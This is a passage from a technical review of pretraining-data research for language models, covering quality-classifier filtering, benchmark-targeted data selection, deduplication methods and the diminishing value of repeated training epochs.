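The choice of good examples matters even more than the choice of method. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on text chosen by four versions of the classifier, each of which kept 10%:

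| Good examples | CORE score |
|---|---|
| Answers to instructions and questions | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

The published RefinedWeb corpus, which used no such classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale, so a classifier trained to find text like Wikipedia did slightly worse than none. The examples that worked best came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that these examples are far from the usual idea of good text, since they are mostly questions and answers with little encyclopedic or bookish prose. Human quality ratings were also of limited use for finding good training text.

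Li and colleagues found that looser cut-offs scored lower, at 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. Their finished corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens. It is good enough that replacing a third of it with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and forum answers lowered the scores of small models, although the same mixture raised scores when added to C4 and RefinedWeb.

A comparison with FineWeb-Edu at a fixed model size shows most clearly how much DCLM-Baseline reduces the amount of training text needed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1 on CORE, while one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9. Per token, DCLM-Baseline was therefore worth more than twice as much as FineWeb-Edu on these tests.

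Li and colleagues also compare their model with Meta's Llama 2, which has the same number of parameters but was trained on seven times as many tokens. Their model scored 5 points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, but 0.3 points lower on CORE and 2.3 points lower on the average of all 53 tests in DataComp-LM. The reduction in tokens needed to match Llama 2 was therefore more than 7× on MMLU and less than 7× on the other two measures. The two teams used different training recipes, so the difference isn't all due to the text.

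### FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC and Ultra-FineWeb

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on primary and middle school material so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a second model, which takes much less compute to run, to imitate the ratings, and kept every FineWeb page with a score of at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

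Models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens, improved from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Penedo and colleagues also report that models trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while those trained on Matrix, the next best corpus on this test, needed 300 billion. This 7.9-fold difference can't be attributed to the classifier alone, because the two corpora also differ in their sources and processing.

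To build Nemotron-CC (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia sorted pages into quality tiers using several classifiers. A language model then rewrote the lowest tier once and the highest tier in five styles. The corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewritten text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that training only on the high-quality part takes 1.7 times less compute than training on the whole corpus. The rewritten text makes a large difference. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5 on ten tests when trained on the full corpus and 55.6 when trained on the original pages alone, about the same as one trained on Li and colleagues' rule-filtered pool (56.0).

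The fourth corpus, which Patel and Han chose to represent 2025, is *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025). To choose good examples, researchers normally test candidates by training a model from scratch, which takes about 1,200 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 1 billion parameters. Wang, Fu and colleagues instead took a nearly finished model, made the candidate text 30% of its last 10 billion training tokens, and measured how much the model improved. This takes 110 hours. The examples that passed included textbooks, synthetic lessons, instructions with answers, and pages that a language model had rated highly.

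A fastText classifier trained on these examples reduced FineWeb to Ultra-FineWeb, a corpus of about 1 trillion English tokens, or 7% of the original. Wang and colleagues then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens from each of three corpora. On nine tests, the model trained on FineWeb averaged 42.3, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 for Ultra-FineWeb. The team doesn't convert these scores into savings in tokens or compute.

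| Corpus | Share kept | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.6% of raw tokens | More than 2× per token over FineWeb-Edu on CORE |
| FineWeb-Edu | 9% of FineWeb | 7.9× fewer tokens than Matrix on MMLU |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | Not comparable | 1.7× less compute than all of Nemotron-CC |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 7% of FineWeb | 3.6 points over FineWeb on nine tests |

Multiplying these gains together would be a mistake, because each has a different baseline and a different test. Ultra-FineWeb's average gain of 3.6 points is also very uneven across tests. Scores on the two ARC tests rose by 10.5 and 11.4 points, which together make up two thirds of the total improvement across all nine tests. Scores on HellaSwag and on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, changed by less than 0.2 points.

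### What a quality score measures

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on the pages these filters select often does not make it better at predicting the good examples. It should if the filters work by finding web pages similar to the good examples, which is the usual explanation.

Researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on text from RedPajama-V2, a lightly processed web corpus, filtered using several sets of good examples and many cut-offs. As the filter became stricter, scores on ARC-Easy, the easier of the two ARC tests, generally rose, while loss on the good examples usually fell and then rose. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

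The reason lies in what the classifier learns. An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is how likely the page would be among the good examples and p_web(x) is how likely it would be on the ordinary web. Ranking pages by this score is the same as ranking them by the ratio of p_good to p_web. A page can therefore rank highly because it is unusual for the web, even if it isn't typical of the good examples. A page that is common in both collections gets a middling score, and a strict filter removes it.

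Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one set of good examples into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the highest-scoring tenth but rose sharply on the lowest. They also tried a method that matches the good examples as a whole. This method gave a lower loss than the classifier on a general set of instructions and answers when that set was the target, but it gave worse test scores.

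They conclude that classifier filtering helps mainly by removing bad text. To support this, they used a classifier to select a large set of good pages, then trained a second classifier on that set and kept only the top 1% of its choices. A model trained on the first set scored 50.1%, and one trained on the second scored 53.8%. Neither model ran out of text, so adding more pages like those in the first set would not have helped.

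The scores also reflect things that have little to do with quality. One classifier scored short pages higher because its good examples were short. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favors longer pages, according to Wang and colleagues, who found that FineWeb-Edu's pages were longer on average than FineWeb's.

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter definition of quality, under which text is cleaner if a model trained on it has a lower loss even on dirty text than a model trained on the dirty text itself. When they created dirty text by shuffling the words of some documents, cleaner mixtures mostly passed this test, but text chosen by a quality classifier failed it. The classifier-chosen text should have passed if filtered tokens were simply ordinary web tokens with less noise, as the idea of a constant data multiplier assumes.

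### How much of the gain is a match to the test

Every team that tunes a filter by checking benchmark scores is indirectly selecting text that suits those benchmarks. In July 2025, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* introduced a method that selects such text directly, called BETR, for benchmark-targeted ranking. The Apple-led team converted practice questions from benchmarks and 10 million web pages into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. For each question, they ranked all the pages by similarity, then gave each page its best rank across all the questions. They trained a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% of pages and used it to score the rest of the corpus.

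The team trained more than 500 models and fitted scaling laws to their benchmark scores. They aimed one version of BETR at ten common tests, including MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and another at 39 different tests. The table compares four selections from Li and colleagues' rule-filtered pool. Each classifier keeps 10% of the tokens, and the scores are for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

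| Selection | Compute saved on the ten tests | Score on the ten tests | Score on the other 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 1.0× | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline's classifier | 2.6× | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the other 39 | 3.1× | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten tests | 4.7× | 66.5 | 44.2 |

The last row shows that a compute multiplier measured on one set of tests may not hold on others. Text that reduced the compute needed by 4.7× on ten varied and widely used tests gave no improvement on 39 others. Leaked test questions don't explain the result, because the team had removed overlaps with the ten tests, and doing so made almost no difference.

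The savings from DCLM-Baseline's classifier also varied by benchmark. It saved 10.2× on ARC-Easy and 5.7× on MMLU, but only 1.2× on HellaSwag and nothing on PIQA, a test of everyday physical tasks. Perhaps the facts needed for science questions are concentrated in certain pages, which a filter can find, while the skills needed for HellaSwag are spread across nearly all prose.

Patel and Han's 12× figure is based on OLMES, a set of tests that includes all nine that Wang and colleagues used to evaluate Ultra-FineWeb. If Wang and colleagues also used those tests to guide their choice of good examples, which seems likely, the 2025 corpus had an advantage on OLMES that OpenWebText did not have.

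The BETR results give a rough idea of the size of such an advantage. Aiming at the 39 other tests still saved 3.1× on the ten common ones, or 73% of the gain from aiming at the ten directly, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the same share of Patel and Han's gain were general, 12× would shrink to about 6×. The general share could be smaller, because the 39 tests resemble the ten, and text aimed at the ten brought no gain on the 39. On Nemotron-CC, however, text aimed at the ten raised scores on the 39 by 3.5 points, compared with 5.6 points for text aimed at the 39 themselves. A match to the test can therefore account for between about a quarter and all of a filter's measured gain.

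### How strict a filter should be at larger scale

A filter that helps a small model might hold back a large one. The BETR team compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, and fitted a formula for the best share to keep:

best share (in %) = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25

C is the training compute in FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the best share by 1.8, from 4% at 10^20 FLOP to 22% at 10^23. On Li and colleagues' rule-filtered pool, the exponent was only 0.14, and the best share rose from 4% to 10% over the same range.

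These similar-looking exponents have very different implications. Taken literally, the first formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so developers with more compute than that should not filter Nemotron-CC at all. The second reaches 100% at about 10^30 FLOP. Neither figure is a serious forecast, since the runs used to fit the formulas stopped at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the team says another kind of curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%.

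The formulas also assume that developers enlarge the model along with the training text. When the team kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it for longer, the best share grew more slowly, as the 0.13 power of the number of tokens. Companies often train small models for a very long time because small models are cheaper to run, and strict filters should remain useful for longer in such training.

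Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with ordinary quality classifiers and found nothing clear after allowing for noise. They suspect that extrapolation explains the disagreement. This is a reasonable explanation for the 30% that the BETR team recommends at 10^23 FLOP, but the rise from 3% to 10% occurs between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and real runs cover much of that range. The largest model that Nait Saada and colleagues list used about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, so their experiments may have been too small to show the best share changing, in which case the two results are compatible.

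Wang and colleagues mention a related reversal. After 8 billion training tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on HellaSwag than one trained on FineWeb, but after 380 billion, the FineWeb model was ahead on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. However, Li and colleagues found that ten ways of preparing text ranked in much the same order with small models as with large ones. Results at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 400 million and 0.98 with results at 3 billion. Rankings are therefore fairly stable when models train on about 20 tokens per parameter and the text doesn't run out, but whether they stay stable when it does is an open question.

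### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues studied that case with a random sample of 670 million tokens from the raw pool. They applied five filters to the sample, so a stricter filter left less text to train on. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as many times as gave the best result, and measured average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a corpus of synthetic textbooks and stories.

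For the smallest model, unfiltered text never beat the text from four of the five filters and showed no sign that it would. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat the text from all five, and it did so earlier for larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from the largest model trained on the unfiltered text.

The work of Nait Saada and colleagues suggests that unfiltered text looks better when compared by loss than by test score. But Mohri and colleagues saw roughly the same pattern on ARC-Easy, PIQA and a test of social situations as with loss, although the test results were much noisier.

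They next added junk to the sample, either random strings of made-up words or extra web pages with their words in random order. Both hurt small models. As the models grew, the random strings did less damage and the shuffled pages became useful. A 330-million-parameter model trained on real text plus up to several times as much shuffled text ended up better than one trained on real text alone. Only the most extreme mixture, with eight times as much shuffled text as real text, had not caught up by the end of training, and it was still improving.

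A shuffled page still has some information, because words like "France", "capital" and "Paris" appear together in any order, and the pages were new to the model. The experiment therefore shows that large models can learn something from terrible text, but not that they can withstand any amount of harm from it. The shuffled pages did remove the advantage when the team measured only the first token of each document, where nothing yet indicates whether the page is shuffled.

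To explain the effect of model size, Mohri and colleagues describe a simple predictor that has to learn several unrelated tasks, some useful and some not. The predictor's capacity is a number r, called its rank. Its avoidable error is

σ(r+1)² + σ(r+2)² + …

where σ(1), σ(2) and so on measure the importance of each component of the tasks, in decreasing order. A predictor with enough capacity learns them all, and the useless tasks cost it nothing. A smaller one has to leave something out, and junk can take the place of something useful.

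False statements are a different matter, because a large model could learn them as facts. By another simple model in the paper, removing text lowers the loss on a factual question by

−ln(p + (1 − p) × w/r)

Here p is the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, w is the share of wrong text that the filter keeps, and r is now the share of right text that it keeps. The filter helps only if w is smaller than r. To see how common wrong answers are, the team had a language model check web pages related to exam questions. In astronomy, it found an average of 2.03 pages that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. With those numbers as a rough guide, p is 0.94, and even a perfect filter could lower the loss by only 0.07.

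Unfiltered text needs more training to overtake filtered text as the pool grows. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it overtook text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, it never did so on the largest sample. Mohri and colleagues also trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, and fitted two scaling laws to estimate how much compute unfiltered text would need to overtake filtered text for the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens. One law assumes 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assumes four passes over the text. Both give about 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times Mohri and colleagues' estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far.

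The agreement between the two provides limited reassurance because they describe very different models. At 10^30 FLOP, training on 600 tokens per parameter means a model with 17 trillion parameters and about 42 passes over the pool, while training for four passes means a model with 170 trillion parameters. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample in the experiments and contains far more duplicates than a small random sample, but the team did not study the effect of duplicates. The crossing is with the RefinedWeb rules, which keep 13% of the text, and cannot be applied precisely to DCLM-Baseline. The experiments also did not cover mixture-of-experts models, synthetic text or post-training.

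It is therefore far from certain that training a frontier model on unfiltered text will ever be best. There is much stronger evidence that the best filter gets looser as compute grows relative to the supply of text.

### The break-even for a raw gigabyte

When text is scarce, a filter must raise the average value of a token enough to make up for the tokens it discards. DCLM-Baseline's filter kept 2.1% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample. At that rate, a raw gigabyte of 222 million tokens shrinks to 4.7 million. For the gigabyte to be worth as much as before, each remaining token must be worth about 48 unfiltered tokens (1/0.021).

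| Filter | Share of raw tokens kept | Break-even value of a kept token |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 2.0 |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 2.2 |
| English only | 28.2% | 3.5 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 7.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 48 |

Much of the 48 comes from discarding text in other languages, which a developer could use in a multilingual model. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 7% of the English text and needs a value of about 13 relative to that text alone.

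The measured gains in the BETR comparison were well below break-even. Each classifier kept 10% of a pool that had already passed the rules, so a kept token had to be worth 10 times as much as an average token in the pool to make up for the discarded text. DCLM-Baseline's classifier cut compute by a factor of 2.6, and the best version of BETR cut it by a factor of 4.7. These savings slightly understate the value of a token, because the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed at 10 to 12 with every filter. With the constants from the worked example and a model of about 7 billion parameters, a 2.6× saving in compute corresponds to about 2.9 effective tokens per token, and a 4.7× saving to about 6. Filtering with DCLM-Baseline's classifier therefore left each gigabyte of the original pool worth about 29% of what it had been.

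Mohri and colleagues tested this more directly. Because 2.1% of their small sample was only 14 million tokens, they repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. With a large enough model and enough training, the 670 million unfiltered tokens still gave better results, so a DCLM-Baseline token was worth less than 6.7 raw tokens in that setting.

None of this matters much to a developer who is short of compute. A compute-optimal model with 7 billion parameters needs about 140 billion tokens. At a yield of 2.1%, that takes 6.7 trillion raw tokens, less than 3% of the pool. The discarded text has no value to this developer, who lacks the compute to train on it, so even a filter that raised the value of each remaining token by 10% would be worth using if it took little compute to run. A fastText classifier can score 15 trillion tokens in about 1,000 hours on a machine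 with 80 processors, and many developers can then share the result.

The balance between quality and quantity changes when a single training run can use up the filtered corpus. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Mohri and colleagues' figure for the current frontier, would need about 41 trillion tokens at the same ratio. A developer with that much compute has to loosen the filter, find other text or train on the same pages again.

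## Duplicate text and repeated passes

A training run with as much compute as the largest current ones would pass over DCLM-Baseline about eleven times if it used no other text. Text also repeats within a single pass, because websites copy one another and crawlers collect the same pages repeatedly. A few repeats do almost no harm, but many can leave a model worse than if training had stopped earlier. The number of repeats at which this harm begins depends mostly on how much unique text there is for each parameter.

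### Finding copies

A program can easily find identical pages by computing a short fingerprint of each page and looking for matches. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, this step removed 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion. A search for near-copies then removed another 24%.

Copied passages inside otherwise different pages are harder to find. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) joined a whole corpus into one long string and sorted every position alphabetically by the text that starts there. Copies of the same passage end up next to each other in this sorted list, called a suffix array, so a single scan finds them all. They removed repeats of 50 tokens or more.

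Many pages differ only in a name or a date. Developers find these with a method called MinHash, which breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity of two pages is the number of runs that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take far too long, so the program uses a hash function to turn each run into an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest number for each page. Two pages get the same smallest number with a probability equal to their similarity.

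For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues did this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. They treated two pages as copies if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. For pages with similarity s, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The chance that two pages match is 5% if they share half their runs, 77% if they share three quarters and more than 99.9% if they share nine tenths. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions, which gives nearly the same chance for pages that share three quarters but only 0.04% for pages that share half. The program groups matching pages into clusters and keeps one page from each.

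### The value of a corpus without copies

Lee and colleagues found that 3% of the documents in C4 and 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, had a near-copy elsewhere in the same corpus. The makers of both had already tried to remove duplicates. One 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4.

They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without the copies. The models did about equally well on test documents that had no copy in C4. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, even though the model had trained on fewer tokens. Removing copies also reduced memorisation. When the models wrote text without a prompt, 1.9% of the tokens from the model trained on the original C4 belonged to long passages copied from its training text, compared with less than 0.2% for the models trained without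 the copies.

The model trained on the original C4 did better only on test documents that had copies in the training text. This is another reason not to compare corpora by loss on their own held-out text. Nearly 5% of C4's held-out documents had a near-copy in the training portion, and for RealNews the share was 14%. Lee and colleagues also tested an existing model trained on sentences from news commentary, and its perplexity was 10.1 on test sentences with a near-copy in the training text and 23.6 on the rest.

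Deduplication reduces the number of tokens but can raise the value of each remaining gigabyte. Removing near-copies within each crawl cut the filtered text behind FineWeb from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. If a model would have learned nothing from the 16 trillion tokens removed, the remaining text is worth as much as the whole was, so each gigabyte of it is worth 1.8 times as much. The value per gigabyte of text before deduplication would stay the same. If the copies did harm, removing them would raise that value too.

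### A small sample repeated many times

Repeating a small part of the training data many times can do a lot of harm. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique, and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. When the sample was 0.1% of the training tokens and was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did almost as badly as one with 340 million.

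With the constants from the worked example, an 800-million-parameter model would reach that loss on about 24 billion unique tokens. Those constants come from a different corpus, so the figure is rough, but it implies that replacing a tenth of the training text with repeats removed about three quarters of the text's value.

Repeating a larger sample a few times, or a tiny one thousands of times, did little damage. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the worst case is a sample small enough for the model to memorise but large enough that doing so uses up much of its capacity. The damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated sample approached zero, which supports this explanation.

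The repeats hurt some abilities far more than others. When only 3% of the tokens were repeated, the most harmful number of repeats raised general loss as much as making the model about 15% smaller. On a test of continuing a paragraph that had already appeared several times in the prompt, the model did as badly as one a third of its size. Models use the same ability to pick up patterns from a prompt, so a corpus with some kinds of duplicates can be worse than its loss indicates.

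The team extrapolates that even two passes over part of the text could noticeably harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They expect less damage in practice because developers train such models on far more than 100 billion tokens. More recent results show less harm from moderate repetition. Chai and Xiong trained models on 20 tokens per parameter and took half of the tokens from a sample repeated eight times. On web text, this raised loss by 0.032 bits per byte for a model with 45 million parameters and by 0.022 for one with 1.2 billion. With two passes over the sample, loss rose by at most 0.004.

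### Copies across crawls

Removing fewer copies can produce better training text. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 crawls, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. Models trained on the result did little better than models trained on text with all its copies, and much worse than models trained on RefinedWeb. When the team instead removed copies only within each crawl, the models matched RefinedWeb.

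Their explanation is that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies. Removing copies from clusters with fewer than about 100 copies, or roughly one per crawl, may do more harm than good. That would fit the result for the 2013 crawl, where pages with copies in later crawls made better training text. Keeping one copy per crawl gives such pages more weight.

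*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used a similar method. It split Common Crawl into 100 parts, each with a hundredth of every crawl, and removed duplicates only within each part. A page with a million copies could therefore keep at most about 100, while a page with ten would probably keep most of them.

A developer who deletes all the copies can still repeat the remaining text by training for another epoch, but loses the information about which pages had many copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one page per cluster of copies and stores a weight that rises with the size of the cluster. It caps the weight for very large clusters, which are usually spam or boilerplate. Developers can use the weights to decide how often to repeat each page.

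### Repeating the whole corpus

In 2023, most developers still trained large language models for a single epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what further epochs are worth. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on parts of C4, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They then put an effective amount of data into the Chinchilla law:

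effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and r is the number of extra epochs after the first. R* is a fitted constant, about 15, that sets how quickly repeats lose their value.

For four epochs, r = 3 and the exponential is e^(−0.2) = 0.819. The repeats add 15 × 0.181 × U = 2.72U, so the total is 3.72U, and repeated tokens are worth 91% of fresh ones on average. For 40 epochs, the exponential is e^(−2.6) = 0.074 and the total is 14.9U, so 40 passes are worth about as much as one pass over 15 times as much unique text. The total stays below 16U however long training continues.

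Much of the evidence for training up to four epochs comes from one comparison. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. In a separate test with smaller models, scores on 19 language tasks did not drop significantly up to about four epochs. But the loss curve is so flat at this point that a 0.5% difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in the amount of text. With the constants from the worked example, the repeated run did as well as a single pass over about 149 billion unique tokens. A repeated token was therefore worth about 0.78 of a fresh one, which is still very good for text that needs no further collection.

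R* also varies between experiments. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to their own models and refitted it to the published runs from 2023. They trained their models on FineWeb with two strengths of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so makes memorising harder.

| Runs used for the fit | R* | 4 epochs | 40 epochs | Limit |
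|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, original fit | 15 | 3.7U | 14.9U | 16U |
| The same study's runs, refitted | 23.8 | 3.8U | 20.2U | 24.8U |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5U | 8.7U | 8.8U |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 3.7U | 14.1U | 15.0U |

All four fits nearly agree at four epochs, which explains why "up to four epochs" has held up as a rule of thumb, but they differ by more than a factor of two at 40 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues never trained for more than 16 epochs, so their 40-epoch figures are extrapolations.

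Muennighoff and colleagues also tested other ways to train with limited text. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower scores on language tasks. Removing every C4 document that shared 100 characters with another left 21 billion of 178 billion tokens, and training for four epochs on the remainder did not improve test scores. C4 is already fairly clean, and filtering helped more on a noisier corpus. Such a strict rule also discards a lot of text to remove short overlaps.

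### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong measured the value of a repeated token without assuming a formula for how that value declines with repetition. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on web text for 1 to 16 epochs. The runs used 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. For each model size, they also measured how loss changed with the amount of fresh text.

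For a model trained on D tokens in total, of which U are unique, they read the effective tokens, U_eq, off that curve. The value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

An η of 1 means that repeated text was as good as fresh text, and 0 means that it added nothing. In a separate experiment, a model with 59 million parameters trained twice on the same 25 billion tokens and did as well as it would have on 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second pass was worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens, so η = 0.85. But changing the measured loss by 0.002 bits per byte, about the smallest difference the experiment could resolve, can move η as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

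In the main experiment, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Later epochs were worth less, especially when the model trained on few tokens per parameter. Over eight epochs, a repeated token was worth on average about 0.65 fresh tokens at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5 tokens per parameter.

Chai and Xiong call the point where η falls to one half the critical epoch count, and fit it with

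R_c = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

That gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The first figure is slightly too high, since the measured values up to 20 tokens per parameter were between 4.0 and 5.3. Model size made hardly any difference.

Chai and Xiong's result gives repeated text much less value than the older formula does. Under the older formula, with R* at 15, the average repeated token is worth at least half as much as a new one until about the 25th epoch. For the run of eleven epochs on DCLM-Baseline, that formula values the average repeated token at 0.73 of a new one, while Chai and Xiong's result implies less than half. Neither study used models anywhere near that large.

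Differences in training probably account for part of the gap. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay and a newer optimiser called Muon. In a side experiment at one model size, they compared Muon with AdamW, the more common choice. At a fixed number of training tokens, using four epochs instead of fresh text raised loss by 0.011 bits per byte with Muon and 0.005 with AdamW. Muon still gave the better model at four epochs.

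### Larger models and the same text

Chai and Xiong also measured what repetition costs compared with training on the same number of fresh tokens. The rise in loss depended almost entirely on one quantity:

z = r × N/U

Here r is again the number of extra epochs, so z is r divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The rise in loss, in bits per byte, was about 0.0203 × z^1.07. For this formula, N has to include the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, because they make up more than half of the smallest model.

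Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters is trained on 20 billion tokens. With four epochs over 5 billion unique tokens, z is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and the loss rises by 0.012. With 16 epochs over 1.25 billion unique tokens, z is 15 × 1/1.25 = 12 and the loss rises by 0.29. Quadrupling the epochs makes the increase in loss about 25 times as large, because each token is repeated more often and there are fewer unique tokens.

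The same quantity explains why large models seem to tolerate less repetition. If the amount of unique text stays the same, z grows with the model. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens. For the five largest, loss reached a minimum within 32 epochs and then rose again:

| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Epochs at lowest loss | Change in loss from 1 to 32 epochs (bits per byte) |
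|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 7.9 | 15.3 | −0.087 |
| 252 million | 4.0 | 7.9 | −0.056 |
| 511 million | 2.0 | 5.8 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 4.1 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | 0.5 | 3.6 | +0.496 |

With 2.5 unique tokens of web text per parameter, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for all model sizes from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A small experiment can therefore give a usable epoch count for a large run, but only if both use the same ratio of unique tokens to parameters.

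The order in which text is repeated matters as well as the number of epochs. Repeating each piece of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with making full passes over the corpus. Repetition also raised loss sooner on code than on prose. By the 16th epoch on a small amount of text, loss on code from GitHub had risen 0.16 above its minimum, while loss on books had not risen. The best number of epochs therefore depends on the content of the corpus, and a developer might do better to repeat prose more often than code.

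### When repetition makes a model worse

The effective-data formula cannot reproduce the +0.496 in the last row of the table. In that formula, repeats add between zero and their full number of tokens, so effective data is never less than U. The formula therefore never predicts a higher loss for repeated training than for a single epoch on the same text. In Chai and Xiong's main experiment, 21 of the 80 repeated runs that had a matching one-epoch run ended with a higher loss than that run.

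Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula badly underestimated the final loss of runs in which loss rose partway through training, such as some with 44 epochs. Letting η go below zero only partly helps, because the worst runs did worse than a model trained once on the smallest amount of fresh text in the experiment, and so had no matching point on the curve.

Lovelace and colleagues solve this by splitting the effect of repetition in two. All training tokens, repeated or not, count in full towards reducing the data term of the Chinchilla law, and a separate term adds the cost of overfitting:

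L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + P × r × N/U

Overfitting means that a model learns particular training texts at the expense of general patterns. P is a constant that depends on how the model is trained, and r × N/U is the quantity Chai and Xiong call z. Lovelace and colleagues fitted this formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. It explained 95% of the variance in loss among the runs with repetition, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. It also fitted the 2023 runs better than the formula developed from them.

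A version with four constants explained 99%. Its penalty grows as r^1.68, so each extra epoch does more damage than the one before. The following table uses the paper's constants for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens.

| Epochs | Data term | Overfitting term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 |
| 4 | 0.778 | 0.033 | 0.810 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.713 |
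| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.914 |

Of these four choices, eight epochs is the best. Sixteen epochs is worse than four, but still far better than one. A single data multiplier cannot describe the effect of repeated text, because repeating the same tokens lowers the loss at first and raises it later.

Researchers can also use P to compare training methods. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. Strong weight decay gave a higher loss when the models trained for only one epoch, so it helps only when text is scarce. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the best configuration under strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the best under standard weight decay.

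### A larger model or more epochs

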